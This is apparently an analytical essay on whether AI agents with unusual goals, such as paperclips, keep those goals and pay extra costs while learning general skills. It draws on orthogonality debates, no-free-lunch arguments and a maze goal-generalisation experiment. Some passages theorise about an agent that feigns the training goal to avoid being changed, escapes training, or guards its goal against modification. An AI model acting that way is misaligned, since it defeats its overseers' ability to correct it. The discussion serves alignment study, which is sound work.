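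An agent can avoid some of the loss by learning to predict what will happen instead of learning only what earns a reward. If it had watched people handle scrap and tried to predict the outcome, it would have learned that some pieces snap, whatever they sell for. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), a paper by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and colleagues, argues mostly against general systems, but it recommends this kind of training, known as self-supervised learning, because "specializing to a wide range of tasks requires the ability to learn generic knowledge." A predictor's memory is still finite, so it also leaves things out. But it has no particular tendency to leave out whatever its teachers didn't reward, which is the loss that would hurt an agent with an unusual goal most.

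### One change of goal or many

When Millidge first published the essay on his own blog, he wrote as if the orthogonality thesis required goals and intelligence to be separate parts of any capable system. In the version he posted to LessWrong, he used a footnote to distinguish orthogonality *in design*, meaning that people could build an agent to pursue any goal, from orthogonality *at runtime*, meaning that a single agent could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. He was arguing only against the second. One reader, who had always taken design to be the core of the thesis, found the essay very confusing until reaching the footnote. Millidge agreed to move the distinction into the main text and said he needed a better name for his subject, perhaps "well factoredness".

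Other commenters made the same objection. It is a fair defence of weak orthogonality, but it doesn't answer the question of cost.

The one-time cost proposal needs something between design orthogonality and full runtime orthogonality. The paperclip agent keeps one final goal, so it doesn't need full runtime orthogonality. Design orthogonality is too weak, because an agent trained only on paperclips from the start would satisfy it, and that agent couldn't learn from ordinary tasks and teachers. The proposal requires the agent to change direction once in each field, when it starts using skills it learned under other people's rewards to make paperclips.

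Switching between smaller goals, such as getting a permit and repairing a furnace, is a general skill that a profit-seeker needs too. One commenter on Millidge's essay suggested that foundation models, large networks trained on very broad data and then adapted to many uses, can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which roughly means any goal a person might have. If that is right, such a system could already handle nearly all of the paperclip agent's subgoals, since plenty of people want permits and working furnaces. It would lack guidance only on choices that depend on the final goal, such as whether to keep the mill running after every customer has enough paperclips.

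### The no-free-lunch theorem

Millidge presents his trade-off as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem, which people often cite against the idea of general intelligence. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search methods do equally well when one averages over every possible problem. Their setting has a finite set of options and a finite set of possible scores. A problem *f* gives each option a score. A method *a* decides which option to try next from the scores it has seen so far, and *d* is the list of scores it has found after trying *m* different options. The theorem is that the sum

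Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*), taken over all possible problems *f*,

is the same for every method *a*.

For example, suppose an agent that wants iron ore may dig two of three plots. Each plot either has ore or doesn't, so there are eight possible maps. Method A is to dig the first plot and then the second. Method B is to dig the first and, if it is empty, skip to the third. A fails only on the two maps where the first and second plots are empty, and B fails only on the two where the first and third are empty. Both succeed on six of the eight maps, and no method can do better.

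Now suppose that ore comes in continuous stretches, so that the ground changes between ore and no ore at most once along the row. This rules out the map with ore only in the middle and the map with ore only at the ends. B succeeds on five of the remaining six maps and A on four. A succeeds on both of the excluded maps and B on one, so each succeeds on six when all eight maps count.

B's advantage comes from a fact about the ground and doesn't depend on wanting ore. A builder who wants a plot *without* ore should use the same method, checking the first plot and skipping to the third if the first has ore. That also succeeds on five maps out of six. The theorem averages over worlds in which nothing resembles anything else, but agents with different goals in the same world can all use that world's regularities.

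Wolpert and Macready accept that nobody meets every possible problem equally often, but they warn that structure in a set of problems is a reason to prefer one method over another only if the structure is known and the method suits it. An agent that had never noticed that ore comes in stretches would have no grounds for choosing B. This supports the first step of the proposal, in which the agent learns what the world is like, but it also shows where an unusual goal could cause trouble. Wolpert and Macready observe that years of research on the travelling salesman problem have produced methods that suit the versions researchers care about. Nobody has done similar research on problems that only a paperclip maximizer would care about.

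The theorem is a poor guide to that extra difficulty, for two reasons. First, it treats each problem as a list of scores that already combine the world and the goal. The score for digging the third plot depends on both what is under it and what the agent wants, but our paperclip agent knows what it wants and only has to find out about the ground. Second, the theorem counts only how many options a method tries. Wolpert and Macready leave out computing time, and they exclude methods that evaluate partial solutions, as a traveller does when abandoning a half-planned route that is already too long. Millidge's trade-off concerns computing and memory, and it rests on the fact that a system that uses its capacity for one thing has less left for another.

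### One coin after another

In 2017, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, cited the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that general intelligence does not exist. Yudkowsky's response, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), gives a useful picture of the cost of generality.

Yudkowsky compares two rules for predicting a coin. The specialised rule always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for a coin with that bias but very inaccurate for one that lands heads 7% of the time. The general rule, Laplace's rule of succession, starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2). Before the first flip that is 50%. If the first 12 flips include 9 heads, it is 10/14, or about 71%, and if the first 200 include 146, it is 147/202, or about 73%. By then the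 general rule predicts almost as well as the specialised one, and it would have adapted just as easily to the 7% coin. Yudkowsky concludes that the specialised rule has little advantage unless "the first coinflips are very important to your future survival."

For one coin, this is a one-off cost. But with a hundred coins, each with its own bias, Laplace's rule starts again at 50% a hundred times, and a rival who knows the biases predicts each coin better at first. This hardly matters if people flip each coin a million times, but if they flip each one only ten times, the general rule never catches up. Whether the cost of an unusual goal shrinks therefore depends partly on how long the agent stays in each field.

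A better learner than Laplace's rule could reduce this start-up cost. Yudkowsky points out that a person who saw heads, tails, tails repeatedly would predict each flip with near certainty, while Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-third chance of heads. A person might also notice that the last thirty coins all had a bias near 73% and use that as the starting estimate for the next one. If fields of work resemble one another in this way, the start-up cost falls as the agent gains experience; otherwise it stays the same.

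### Whether any intelligence is general

In December 2025 LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and that our sense of being general is an illusion. His example was chess, which people play badly by a computer's standards because they can't remember enough to explore many lines. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he thought that brains and foundation models are approximately Turing machines, so in principle they can learn anything computable "given enough time and memory (and data)". He found it amazing that people could invent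 chess at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun and his colleagues reply in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that even if brains can compute anything in principle, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. On the question of cost, this seems the better reply, because the dispute is about time and memory. An ordinary desktop computer can also run any program, but somebody still had to write the programs. However, the proposal only needs an agent that can master the problems its goal presents in this world, not every possible problem. Hassabis's example of inventing chess is good evidence that people can go far beyond what evolution prepared them for. Yudkowsky similarly points out that people can function on the Moon, while an octopus can't.

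The paper's other arguments concern finite resources. An agent that divides its effort among many tasks has little for each, and training a network on several tasks at once can make it worse at some of them, an effect called negative transfer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, did so well partly because DeepMind designed it for that one task. LeCun and his colleagues doubt that a system that both predicted protein shapes and folded laundry could match a specialist at either task, unless it contained specialised parts.

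All of this applies to ordinary goals too. A profit-seeker that wants to run mills, ships and hospitals has to spread its effort just as a paperclip agent does. The paper's proposed standard for AI is how quickly a system learns new tasks, which is very close to what the proposal calls general learning ability. Under that standard, an agent keeps becoming a specialist in whatever it needs next. It does have to spend resources on each new specialism, but an unusual goal puts it at a disadvantage only if it has to spend more than its rivals.

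*Emergence is Overrated* (2026) takes specialisation further and proposes that general intelligence could be an archipelago of experts, a system of millions of modules that each do one narrow task very well. Its examples include diagnosing diseases of the retina, optimising supply chains and reading legal documents. An agent with an unusual goal could still use these modules, even though a system in which nothing learned for one task helps with another looks like the worst case for the proposal. A module that finds the cheapest way to deliver goods works whatever the delivery is for, so the paperclip agent could use it to move wire, and could use the legal module to read its leases. It would need new modules only for tasks nobody else had. The harder problem would be the part of the system that decides which modules to use and for what.

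Participants in an online debate about general intelligence disagreed about whether a mind can work out new heuristics just by thinking. One imagined someone who had forgotten tic-tac-toe, heard the rules again, and had an hour to prepare for a match against a machine that moves at random. That person would quickly see that taking the centre square is a good move, before playing any games. The participant regarded this as what general intelligence is for. Another thought this ability owed much more to the language and concepts people had accumulated over generations, and that most improvement comes from accumulating detailed knowledge of particular things rather than from a general method. If the second participant is right, the paperclip agent's generator of heuristics is only as good as the concepts it starts with, though many of those, such as the idea of a bottleneck, would still help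 it.

### Why training might leave out the planner

An agent can't work out heuristics for its own goal unless training has given it the means to do so. In 2022 Vendrov argued in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* that training probably wouldn't. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to reduce its errors. Vendrov was disputing the argument from compactness, which Wentworth also uses.

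Vendrov replied that a short program can take an extremely long time to run. Programmers like short programs because their own time is worth more than the computer's. If length were all that mattered, the best way to sort a list might be to shuffle it until it happened to come out in order. A neural network has fixed limits on computation and memory each time it runs. He gives the example of at most 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Any search inside the network uses some of this capacity, which a better set of heuristics could have used instead. Training might well produce a loose bundle of heuristics with no planner among them. If so, the agent would need further training from outside whenever it entered a new field, and the cost would recur.

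He allowed some exceptions. In a maze that changes every time, there are few shortcuts to learn, so search may work better. Evolution also had to fit the instructions for a brain into a small genome, which favours compact solutions in a way that current training doesn't. And his argument doesn't rule out other ways of pursuing a goal. A thermostat, for example, acts on the difference between the current temperature and the desired one.

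Part of Vendrov's disagreement with Wentworth was about the word "search". Vendrov meant evaluating many candidates before choosing one, but Wentworth's general-purpose search can work without that. Vendrov agreed that people solving problems evaluate perhaps a few dozen possibilities, and said he wouldn't call that very search-like. The proposal needs only Wentworth's kind of search. A heuristic generator that produces one good rule of thumb and then stops may need little computation, which helps explain why Wentworth's account of such generators later moved Vendrov towards expecting search.

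Another commenter objected that a bundle of heuristics could never have built a steam engine without a long process of trial and error. Vendrov thought that culture, more than individual skill at search, explains what people can do that other animals can't. If so, the paperclip agent could read everything people have written about steam, which is as useful for making paperclips as for anything else, but nobody would have written much about its more peculiar problems.

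The fixed budget also restricts AI systems less if they reason at length before answering, because they run the network many times. They can try a plan, reject it and try another, even if no single run does much searching. Developers can then train the network on the results, so that it gives similar answers without the long reasoning. A lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare describes this as amortising extended thinking, and contrasts thinking through a new query with learning a direct mapping from data to answers. Such training is the second step of the proposal in practice. But in each new field the agent has to begin with slow thinking, and may lose business to faster rivals in the meantime.

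### Rules of thumb under time pressure

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, discusses why even very capable agents might keep relying on fast rules. His report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes *clean* goal-directedness, where an agent's goal is separate from its all-purpose engine for pursuing goals, from *messy* goal-directedness, where goals, beliefs, skills and habits are mixed together. He thinks people are somewhere in between. They can reason through an unfamiliar task and often do a decent job on the first attempt, so they must have some sort of reusable reasoning engine. But they also do things without having decided to, such as taking a cookie.

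Carlsmith expects varied environments to favour explicit reasoning, and pressure to act fast in a familiar range of situations to favour local rules. In his example, a bond trader with the right instincts for that market will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, even though the same instincts would fail in cryptocurrency trading. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this pressure entirely, because a more intelligent trader still has limited time. The paperclip agent therefore can't replace heuristics for its own goal with general reasoning, and has to acquire them in every field where speed matters.

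But a trader who moves from bonds to cryptocurrency also has to learn new instincts, as does every other newcomer. The paperclip agent is worse off only if it needs different instincts from theirs. In trading it mostly wouldn't, because it trades to make money, as they do.

Carlsmith's other example is harder to dismiss. Adapting a suggestion from Paul Christiano, he imagines two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or the money, but loves doing the work efficiently. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob will hesitate, be gentler with the animals and suffer from disgust. If the aliens had hired Bob, he would have done worse every day than someone who wanted the result, however well he understood the task.

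But Bob's trouble seems to come from caring about something the job harms. A paperclip agent running a bank or a hospital would have no such objection, because it would care only about the effect on paperclips. It may still lack Fred's enthusiasm, which keeps his attention on small details that someone working for the money might miss. Carlsmith notes that many people do well at work they don't value for itself, such as spies working inside governments they despise. So how much an agent loses probably depends on how much the work offends or bores it, and an agent with no feelings about the work might lose very little.

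### What rivals already know

The cost recurs if an agent with an unusual goal takes longer than an ordinary agent to learn the heuristics for each new field, relies on slow search in the meantime, and has to start again in another field before its earlier learning has made up for the lost time. Needing new heuristics in every field is not enough to create this cost, because an ordinary agent has to learn them too.

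Suppose a profit-seeker needs 100 decisions to reach full competence in each new market, because teachers and records show it how, while a paperclip agent needs 500. (These numbers are invented, like the others.) The paperclip agent then makes 400 more decisions at a disadvantage. If the market stays much the same for 10,000 decisions, that is 4% of them. If the market changes completely every 1000 decisions and both agents have to start again, it is 40%, even after a thousand such changes. The paperclip agent can reduce that share by getting better at learning, but not by getting better at paperclips.

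The profit-seeker's advantage comes from its teachers and records, and a good enough learner may not need them. Yudkowsky's example in his MIRI reply is Go. AlphaGo began with a vast collection of human games. Less than two years later, its successor AlphaGo Zero learned from scratch by playing against itself, and within three days it was far better than any human player. Centuries of human play had been only a small head start. Go is a very favourable case, though, because a computer can play millions of games against itself and know for certain who won each one. An agent that runs steel mills can't practise that fast unless it has a reliable simulation.

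Competition can also eliminate an agent that bears the cost only once. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* compares AI systems to firms, which disappear if their performance falls below some threshold. Models that cost too much or make too many mistakes lose out to better-suited ones. Similarly, a new mill that would be the best in the country after five years can still go bankrupt in its second year. A paperclip agent with savings, or with a profitable business in a field it already knows, could survive the slow period and perhaps buy what it lacks from specialists. One that has to earn its living from the first day in each new field may not last long enough for its extra cost to look small.

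## Whether an unusual goal survives the learning of general skills

So far the paperclip agent has learned its skills and kept its goal. But it does most of its learning on tasks that other people set for their own purposes, and learning can change what a learner wants. A student might go to law school to defend poor tenants, do very well there, and leave with all the legal skill she needs to defend them, but wanting mainly to become a partner in a large firm. If the same thing happened to the paperclip agent, it would not want to acquire paperclip heuristics, however easy they were to learn.

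The risk to an unusual goal depends on whether the agent acquires the goal or its general skills first. If an agent wants paperclips from the beginning and learns general skills afterwards, the learning could replace the goal. If it becomes generally capable first and acquires the unusual goal later, the goals it learned along the way might persist, or the new goal might never take hold.

### What the training reward does to a goal

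Ruthenis's account of heuristic generators was part of a defence of *wrapper-minds*. A wrapper-mind is a general problem-solver whose every action serves one fixed goal. Ruthenis thinks training pushes agents to become wrapper-minds whose goal is the training reward or something near it. Training corrects an agent when it scores badly, so it tends to settle on agents that need little correction. Habits aimed at a stand-in for the reward may never need correcting if the environment is simple. But Ruthenis argues that in a sufficiently varied environment, every stand-in fails to match the reward in some situations, so only an agent that aims at the reward itself does well everywhere.

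Suppose trainers reward an agent for profit, but it wants paperclips. While paperclips sell well, it earns as much as an agent that wants profit. If the trainers then put it in a year when nobody buys paperclips, it makes them anyway and loses money, and training weakens whatever led it to do so. Ruthenis adds that the agent will sometimes have barely enough resources to succeed, so spending any of them on another goal means failure. Over many such episodes, training would remove the agent's other goals, and it would remove the most distracting ones fastest.

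If this is right, an agent can't both learn its general skills from other people's tasks and keep a very different goal. This is especially a problem for the proposal because Ruthenis thinks variety and scarcity produce a heuristic generator, so the training that gives the agent its most important skill would also be the most likely to remove its goal.

Ruthenis's main critic disagreed with nearly every step of the argument. They argued that an agent that wants paperclips and understands its situation can make a profit because it expects that training would otherwise change it. Training acts on behaviour, so it can't distinguish this agent from one that wants profit for its own sake. Ruthenis answered that such an agent has more or less turned itself into a profit-seeker, and will act differently from one only in situations unlike any in training, which become rarer as training becomes more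 varied. The critic thought the likeness was superficial, because trainers can give feedback on only a tiny part of the situations an agent could meet, and the agent would go back to pursuing paperclips in the rest.

The critic also pointed out that an agent can receive few corrections without wanting the reward, if it stops trying new things, avoids rewards or escapes from the training process. The critic suspected that the argument was circular as well, because anyone who described a capable agent with some other goal could be told that its training hadn't been varied enough.

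Ruthenis accepted that real training would fall short of the ideal and produce agents that pursued something close to the reward. So even on this view, training for profit could produce an agent that wanted paperclips, if paperclips had been a good enough stand-in for profit. But an agent that wanted paperclips before training began would probably have to understand what training was doing in time to keep that goal. Ruthenis doubted that it would, since *Homo sapiens* spent most of its history as hunter-gatherers and evolution went on shaping people throughout. The critic thought human history supported the other side, because people can use their planning ability for any goal they like, and evolution never restricted it to spreading their genes.

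### The boat that goes in circles

The two then argued about CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game in which a player can score points without finishing the race. In the critic's example, a boat accidentally circles in a lagoon early in training and scores. The reward strengthens circling, and a boat that keeps circling rarely reaches the finish line, so it rarely gets the reward for finishing. Because an agent's habits affect which rewards it encounters, a goal that takes hold early can last even if another would have scored better.

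Ruthenis asked what would happen if trainers rewarded an agent only for winning races, but the agent had also come to like making graceful circles. It could practise both during a race, but training afterwards would strengthen only what had helped it win. Suppose, with invented numbers, that practice during each race temporarily adds one point to each skill, and training then makes a tenth of a point of the racing gain permanent. After a thousand races, the agent is 100 points better at racing and no better at circles. Ruthenis expected the result to be a powerful and quite general heuristic generator that the agent used only for winning races.

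The critic replied that a better generator helps with racing no matter what the agent asks it to do. If the race is in an unfamiliar place and the agent has to build a fast boat first, thinking about the finish line is a distraction. Winning requires different things in different races, so it would be hard to make a generator that was good at winning races and bad at everything else. Some other part of the agent could keep track of the final goal and give the generator one smaller problem at a time.

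Ruthenis could accept that, provided the agent chose those smaller problems in order to win races. So both expected a generator that could work on many different problems, but they disagreed about which goal the agent would have by the time it developed one. This disagreement matters a good deal for the cost of an unusual goal. If Ruthenis is right, an agent that wants paperclips from the start will probably lose that goal during training, but the training would leave behind an ability that somebody might redirect to paperclips afterwards.

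The disagreement seemed to depend on whether a learner can improve by its own standards when training doesn't reward the improvement. The critic thought a useful learner has to. A learner that changed only when it succeeded would make almost no progress on a hard task, because it would rarely succeed. It also needs to learn from its mistakes and from reaching checkpoints it has set for itself. One method that allows this is temporal-difference learning, in which an agent corrects its earlier predictions of reward using its later ones. An agent that learns this way might also get better at things that only it cares about. Ruthenis hadn't been familiar with this point and planned to read about it, so the exchange left it unresolved.

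The critic also described a kind of training that would avoid much of the conflict. Each day the learner tries a new task many times and gets something it likes for each trial it completes, such as sugar water for a rat, a toy for a child or money for an adult. The tasks needn't have anything to do with what the learner wants. A paperclip agent could learn accountancy this way if its trainers rewarded it with paperclips, and caring about paperclips would then help it to learn. But the trainers would have to know what the agent wanted and be willing to supply it. An agent with a usual goal could find such trainers much more easily.

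### An agent that guards its goal

An agent that understood how training was changing it might try to stop the change. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story about Gandhi, who doesn't want anyone to be murdered. Someone offers him a pill that would make him want to kill people. If he knows what the pill does, he refuses it, because he expects that he would then murder people. Similarly, a sufficiently intelligent agent whose current goal is to make paperclips would refuse to turn itself into one that cares about the welfare of living things, because the changed agent would make fewer paperclips.

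Yudkowsky argues that this reasoning applies to goals but not to beliefs. If it applied to beliefs, someone who believes the sky is green should never change their mind, because they would think a future self who believed it was blue was mistaken. But an agent that understands how different worlds would affect its sensors has a good reason to look at the sky and believe what it sees. A paperclip agent has no similar reason to let an observation decide whether it keeps wanting paperclips, since it wouldn't expect that policy to lead to more of them.

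Gandhi, however, knows what the pill will do and can refuse it. The paperclip agent in the first step of the proposal is trained through a huge number of small adjustments, and nobody asks whether it accepts them. The law student would surely have refused a pill that made her stop caring about tenants, but she never faced that choice. Early in its training, the agent also knows too little to predict how a course of study will change it. The argument is therefore much better at explaining why a mature agent keeps its goal than why a beginner does.

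Ruthenis observes that people change their goals all the time, though they can pursue one for years, such as earning a first million dollars, if they care about it enough. Doing so takes willpower. An agent might also have to work to keep its goal, by testing each new kind of learning for side effects or forgoing some useful learning, and it would have to repeat this effort in each new field.

The chance of losing the goal can also add up across domains. Suppose that learning each new domain carries a 1% risk of replacing the agent's goal. After a hundred domains, the chance that it still wants paperclips is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If the risk falls by a tenth with each domain, because the agent gets better at noticing changes in itself, the chance is about 90%. With these invented figures, the goal is safe only if the early risk is small and the agent learns to protect it fairly quickly.

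Theoretical designs exist for agents that keep their goals when they rebuild themselves or create successors. According to Yudkowsky, the most advanced of these designs in early 2017 needed computing time that was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements the agents reasoned about. If the time were 2^(2ⁿ) steps, increasing *n* from three to five would raise it from 256 steps to more than four billion. No real machine could run such an agent on a serious problem. But its designers can give it any goal, so someone who thinks that only kind agents can be stable would have to explain why nobody could ever find an efficient design for agents with other goals.

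Paul Christiano gave some weight to the narrower possibility that only some goals can stay stable in a powerful agent with limited computing power, although it wasn't his main expectation. An agent that retrains its own parts has to check whether they are doing what it wants. It can check fairly easily whether a sensor signal went up, but it may be much harder to check whether the world really contains more paperclips, since a part could learn to fool the camera that counts them. This difficulty would affect any goal about the outside world, though profit might be a little easier to check if the agent cared only about the number in a bank account.

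### Goals made out of concepts

An agent's goal might shift as it learns, even if nobody is trying to change it. Taylor's obliqueness thesis is a general version of this worry. She rejects both strong orthogonality and the *diagonality thesis*, on which final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases. In her view, agents don't divide neatly into beliefs that improve with intelligence and values that stay fixed, and some of what we would call an agent's values will change as it becomes more intelligent.

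One of Taylor's arguments starts from the claim that limited agents take shortcuts and tend to have inconsistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers copper wire to steel, steel to aluminium, and aluminium to copper, and will pay £1 for each swap. After three swaps with a trader, it has the copper wire it started with and £3 less. A more intelligent agent would notice this and change its preferences. Taylor concludes that inconsistent values go naturally with low intelligence and consistent ones with high intelligence, so values and intelligence aren't independent.

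The demand for consistency hardly affects the finished paperclip agent, because "more paperclips are better" is already consistent. But it could affect a beginner, which would probably not have such a clean goal. A beginner might like the feel of wire, the sight of a full box and the sound of the bending machine, and these likings would sometimes conflict. As it resolved the conflicts, it might end up wanting paperclips or full boxes. The demand for consistency doesn't favour either result.

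Taylor next argues that an observer often can't tell beliefs and values apart. Suppose one mill site would yield 100 paperclips in a dry year and none in a wet year, while another would yield 40 in a dry year and 80 in a wet year. An agent that thinks both kinds of year equally likely expects 50 from the first site and 60 from the second, so it chooses the second. Another agent thinks a dry year is twice as likely as a wet one but cares half as much about paperclips made in dry years. It scores the sites at about 33 and 40, so it also chooses the second. The two agents agree about every choice of this kind, because the difference in their values offsets the difference in their beliefs. Beliefs clearly depend on intelligence, so Taylor doubts that values are independent of it.

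Taylor regards this argument as weaker than the one about consistency, and that seems right. A defender of orthogonality needs only one description of an agent on which its goal never changes, even if the goal changes on other descriptions. Taylor replies that nobody has shown how to find such a description for a realistic agent. The best theoretical model she knows of reasoning with limited resources is *logical induction*, in which many programs bet on whether mathematical statements are true, and the market prices serve as the reasoner's degrees of belief. These prices keep shifting to fit one another, even for statements that no proof could settle. If the model also had a symbol for how good an outcome is, the prices of statements about goodness would shift in the same way.

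Taylor's argument about changing concepts applies more directly to paperclips. An agent has to state its goal in terms of the things it thinks exist, and learning changes its view of what exists. A child's idea of a paperclip is good enough for sorting a stationery cupboard. An agent that understands atoms will have to decide whether a bent wire a few molecules thick is a paperclip, and whether anything counts as one in a galaxy without paper. It can't settle these questions by consulting its old goal. Taylor thinks that caring about paperclips is most natural for agents of roughly human intelligence, and that researchers haven't yet found a satisfactory way to translate an old goal into new concepts.

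She also notes that people who have thought longer about certain questions more often accept some surprising answers, such as that most people are far too cautious about bets, or that a perfect computer copy of a person would be conscious. She suggests that more thought leads people to adjust their values to treat like cases alike. But people who enjoy such arguments are also the most likely to spend years thinking about them, so it's hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the thinking.

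Even so, the paperclip agent need not come to want what everyone else wants. If it revises its idea of a paperclip several times, it may end up making something we wouldn't recognise, but its goal would still be unusual. Another participant in these debates argued similarly that someone who tried in good faith to keep making diamonds while becoming more and more intelligent would face hard questions about what counts as a diamond, but could end up doing a great many different things. Wei Dai replied to Taylor that aligning AI seems as important as ever if mature superintelligent agents can still end up with different values and only some of those values match ours.

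The threat to the proposal therefore depends on how much an agent's intelligence determines its goals. Taylor's rough guess is that the angle between intelligence and values is about three degrees, which would leave little room for unusual goals in very capable agents, but she isn't sure what question she is answering with this number. Without a way to measure the angle, her arguments show that a goal is likely to drift, but not that it will drift towards the goals of the agent's teachers or rivals.

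### The price of keeping a goal meaningful

In the 2026 essay on selection pressure, the essayist argues that an agent that wants paperclips carries a recurring burden, called an "alignment tax". Whenever its picture of the world changes, it has to work out again what "paperclip" means, and it has to keep translating between physics and a rough human concept. This burden is trivial in a task like ordering stationery. But the essayist thinks that in a competition to control a galaxy, it could be enough to make the agent lose to a rival that wants power or intelligence for its own sake, because the rival can aim directly at features of the world as it really is.

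The essayist accepts that a paperclip agent can do science and gather resources as a means to making paperclips, but doesn't think this settles which agents will win over a long period of competition. Winning once might not be enough either, because an agent that had defeated all its rivals would still have to repair itself, control its successors and watch for new threats.

Some commenters discussed how much changes in concepts affect goals. One remarked that physics students don't change their taste in art or give up sex after a first course in quantum mechanics, although few courses change a person's picture of matter so much. Others answered that some conceptual changes matter far more than others. They held that losing one's belief in an all-powerful, good God can change a person's goals a great deal, and so might a new view of what makes someone the same person over time. On their account,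 a large increase in intelligence brings many changes in concepts, and a few of those change the agent's goals. The first commenter thought that greater intelligence might change goals directly, not through new concepts.

The example of the physics student also suggests why an unusual goal might require little extra thinking. She still uses the idea of a chair after learning that chairs are mostly empty space, because it's the easiest way to think about where to sit. A paperclip agent needs ideas like "mill", "lorry" and "customer" for its ordinary business, and "paperclip" is no harder to keep than those. It would have to do some difficult thinking when its understanding of physics changed, but it could store the answer and reuse it. It would have to repeat that thinking regularly only if its deepest concepts kept changing, or if it often had to make paperclips under conditions where the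 old answer was no help.

The rivals of an agent that wants paperclips would have to do much the same work to connect their goals to the physical world. Profit is at least as hard to define in physical terms as a paperclip, since it depends on contracts, currencies and what people are willing to accept. Even an agent that wanted intelligence for its own sake would have to decide what counted as intelligence. Goals about ordinary objects and institutions require this work whether or not they are unusual.

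Other participants thought the essay argued against the wrong claim. One understood strong orthogonality as the claim that someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design an agent with a given goal without undue difficulty, if necessary in a universe with no competitors. It doesn't imply that competition is equally likely to produce every goal, which the commenter called obviously false. Another commenter thought an engineer with enough time and money could probably build an agent that kept a narrow, simple goal forever, but that a rich aesthetic goal might contain contradictions nobody would notice until the agent had pursued it for a long time. If so, a goal is more at risk from being complex than from being strange, and a simple goal like making paperclips would be fairly likely to last.

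The essayist's evidence from human history is harder to answer. Our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley has led people to map radiation left over from the early universe, and their wish for status has somehow helped produce abstract mathematics. As people learned more, these drives spread to things that evolution could not have prepared them for. In the same way, an agent that began by liking paperclips might come to like manufacturing in general. It would still care about paperclips, but they would get only part of its attention.

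### Skills first, and a goal afterwards

An agent could avoid much of this danger by having no unusual goal to lose while it learns. The critic of wrapper-minds thought it quite possible that an agent has no goals that apply in every situation, not even the training reward, until it has a decent heuristic generator. Ruthenis asked what such an agent would use the generator for. The critic answered that an agent in a strange place would still think, and might first use the generator to work out how to learn what it can do there. Smaller aims like that would give it plenty of practice. It could acquire a final goal once it was capable, much as the hired engineer did at forty.

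This order brings a different problem, which is that skill at the usual goal can make an unusual one harder to acquire. The critic illustrated this with a thought experiment about MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play chess very well. Suppose somebody starts to reward the trained program only when it sends its king out unprotected towards the enemy pawns. The program has learned to keep its king safe, so it avoids the positions that lead to such a move. It never receives the reward and so has nothing to learn from. A beginner that moved its pieces at random would occasionally make the rewarded move.

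The problem arises when an agent can learn only from rewards it has already received. A planner that could read the new rule would send out the king at once, since it knows chess and can work out which moves would bring the reward. Paperclips are also an easier case than the exposed king, because a good businesswoman makes useful things every day and would come across the reward by accident. The thought experiment suggests that the most extra training would be needed for goals that require an agent to do what its earlier training taught it to avoid.

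### Old goals in new mazes

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens to a goal when training moves on to another. They trained small neural networks to find their way through computer-generated mazes of eight by eight cells, each containing an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned one point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for each step that didn't reach it, and the episode ended after 200 steps if it hadn't arrived. Getting through a maze took the same skill whatever the object, so changing the object changed the goal but not the skill.

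Brown and Young trained twelve agents for three million steps, each to pursue one object. They then trained copies of each agent for another three million steps, each copy on one of eight objects, which gave 96 more agents. They placed every agent in mazes that contained two objects, with 100 mazes for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

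The agents' choices were fairly orderly, although their training hadn't required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating, with a larger gap between two scores meaning a stronger preference. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them, so the agents weren't simply pursuing the last goal they had learned.

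To explain this, Brown and Young built a model in which an agent assigns a value to each colour and shape, and an object's value is the sum of the two. Training on an object raises the values of its features until their total reaches a fixed level. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the fixed level is 4, every feature starts at 0, and training splits each increase equally between colour and shape.

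| Training | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black cross only | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Red cross, then black cross | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In the second row, training on red crosses has already given crosses a value of 2, so a black cross needs only 2 more to reach the fixed level. Black therefore gains 1 instead of 2, while the value of crosses rises further. Even after learning to pursue black crosses, the agent would choose a red cross over a black one about 73% of the time. In the experiments, features shared by two goals also became stronger and held back the others, and the order of the stages could significantly affect an agent's final values. The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. In these networks, shape generally mattered more than colour.

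The model has 57 parameters, which Brown and Young fitted to a larger set of 298 agents, some of them trained with distracting objects in the maze. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that considered only the last stage did worse. A version that ignored the order of the stages did nearly as well as the full model, so order seems to explain fairly little of the difference between agents.

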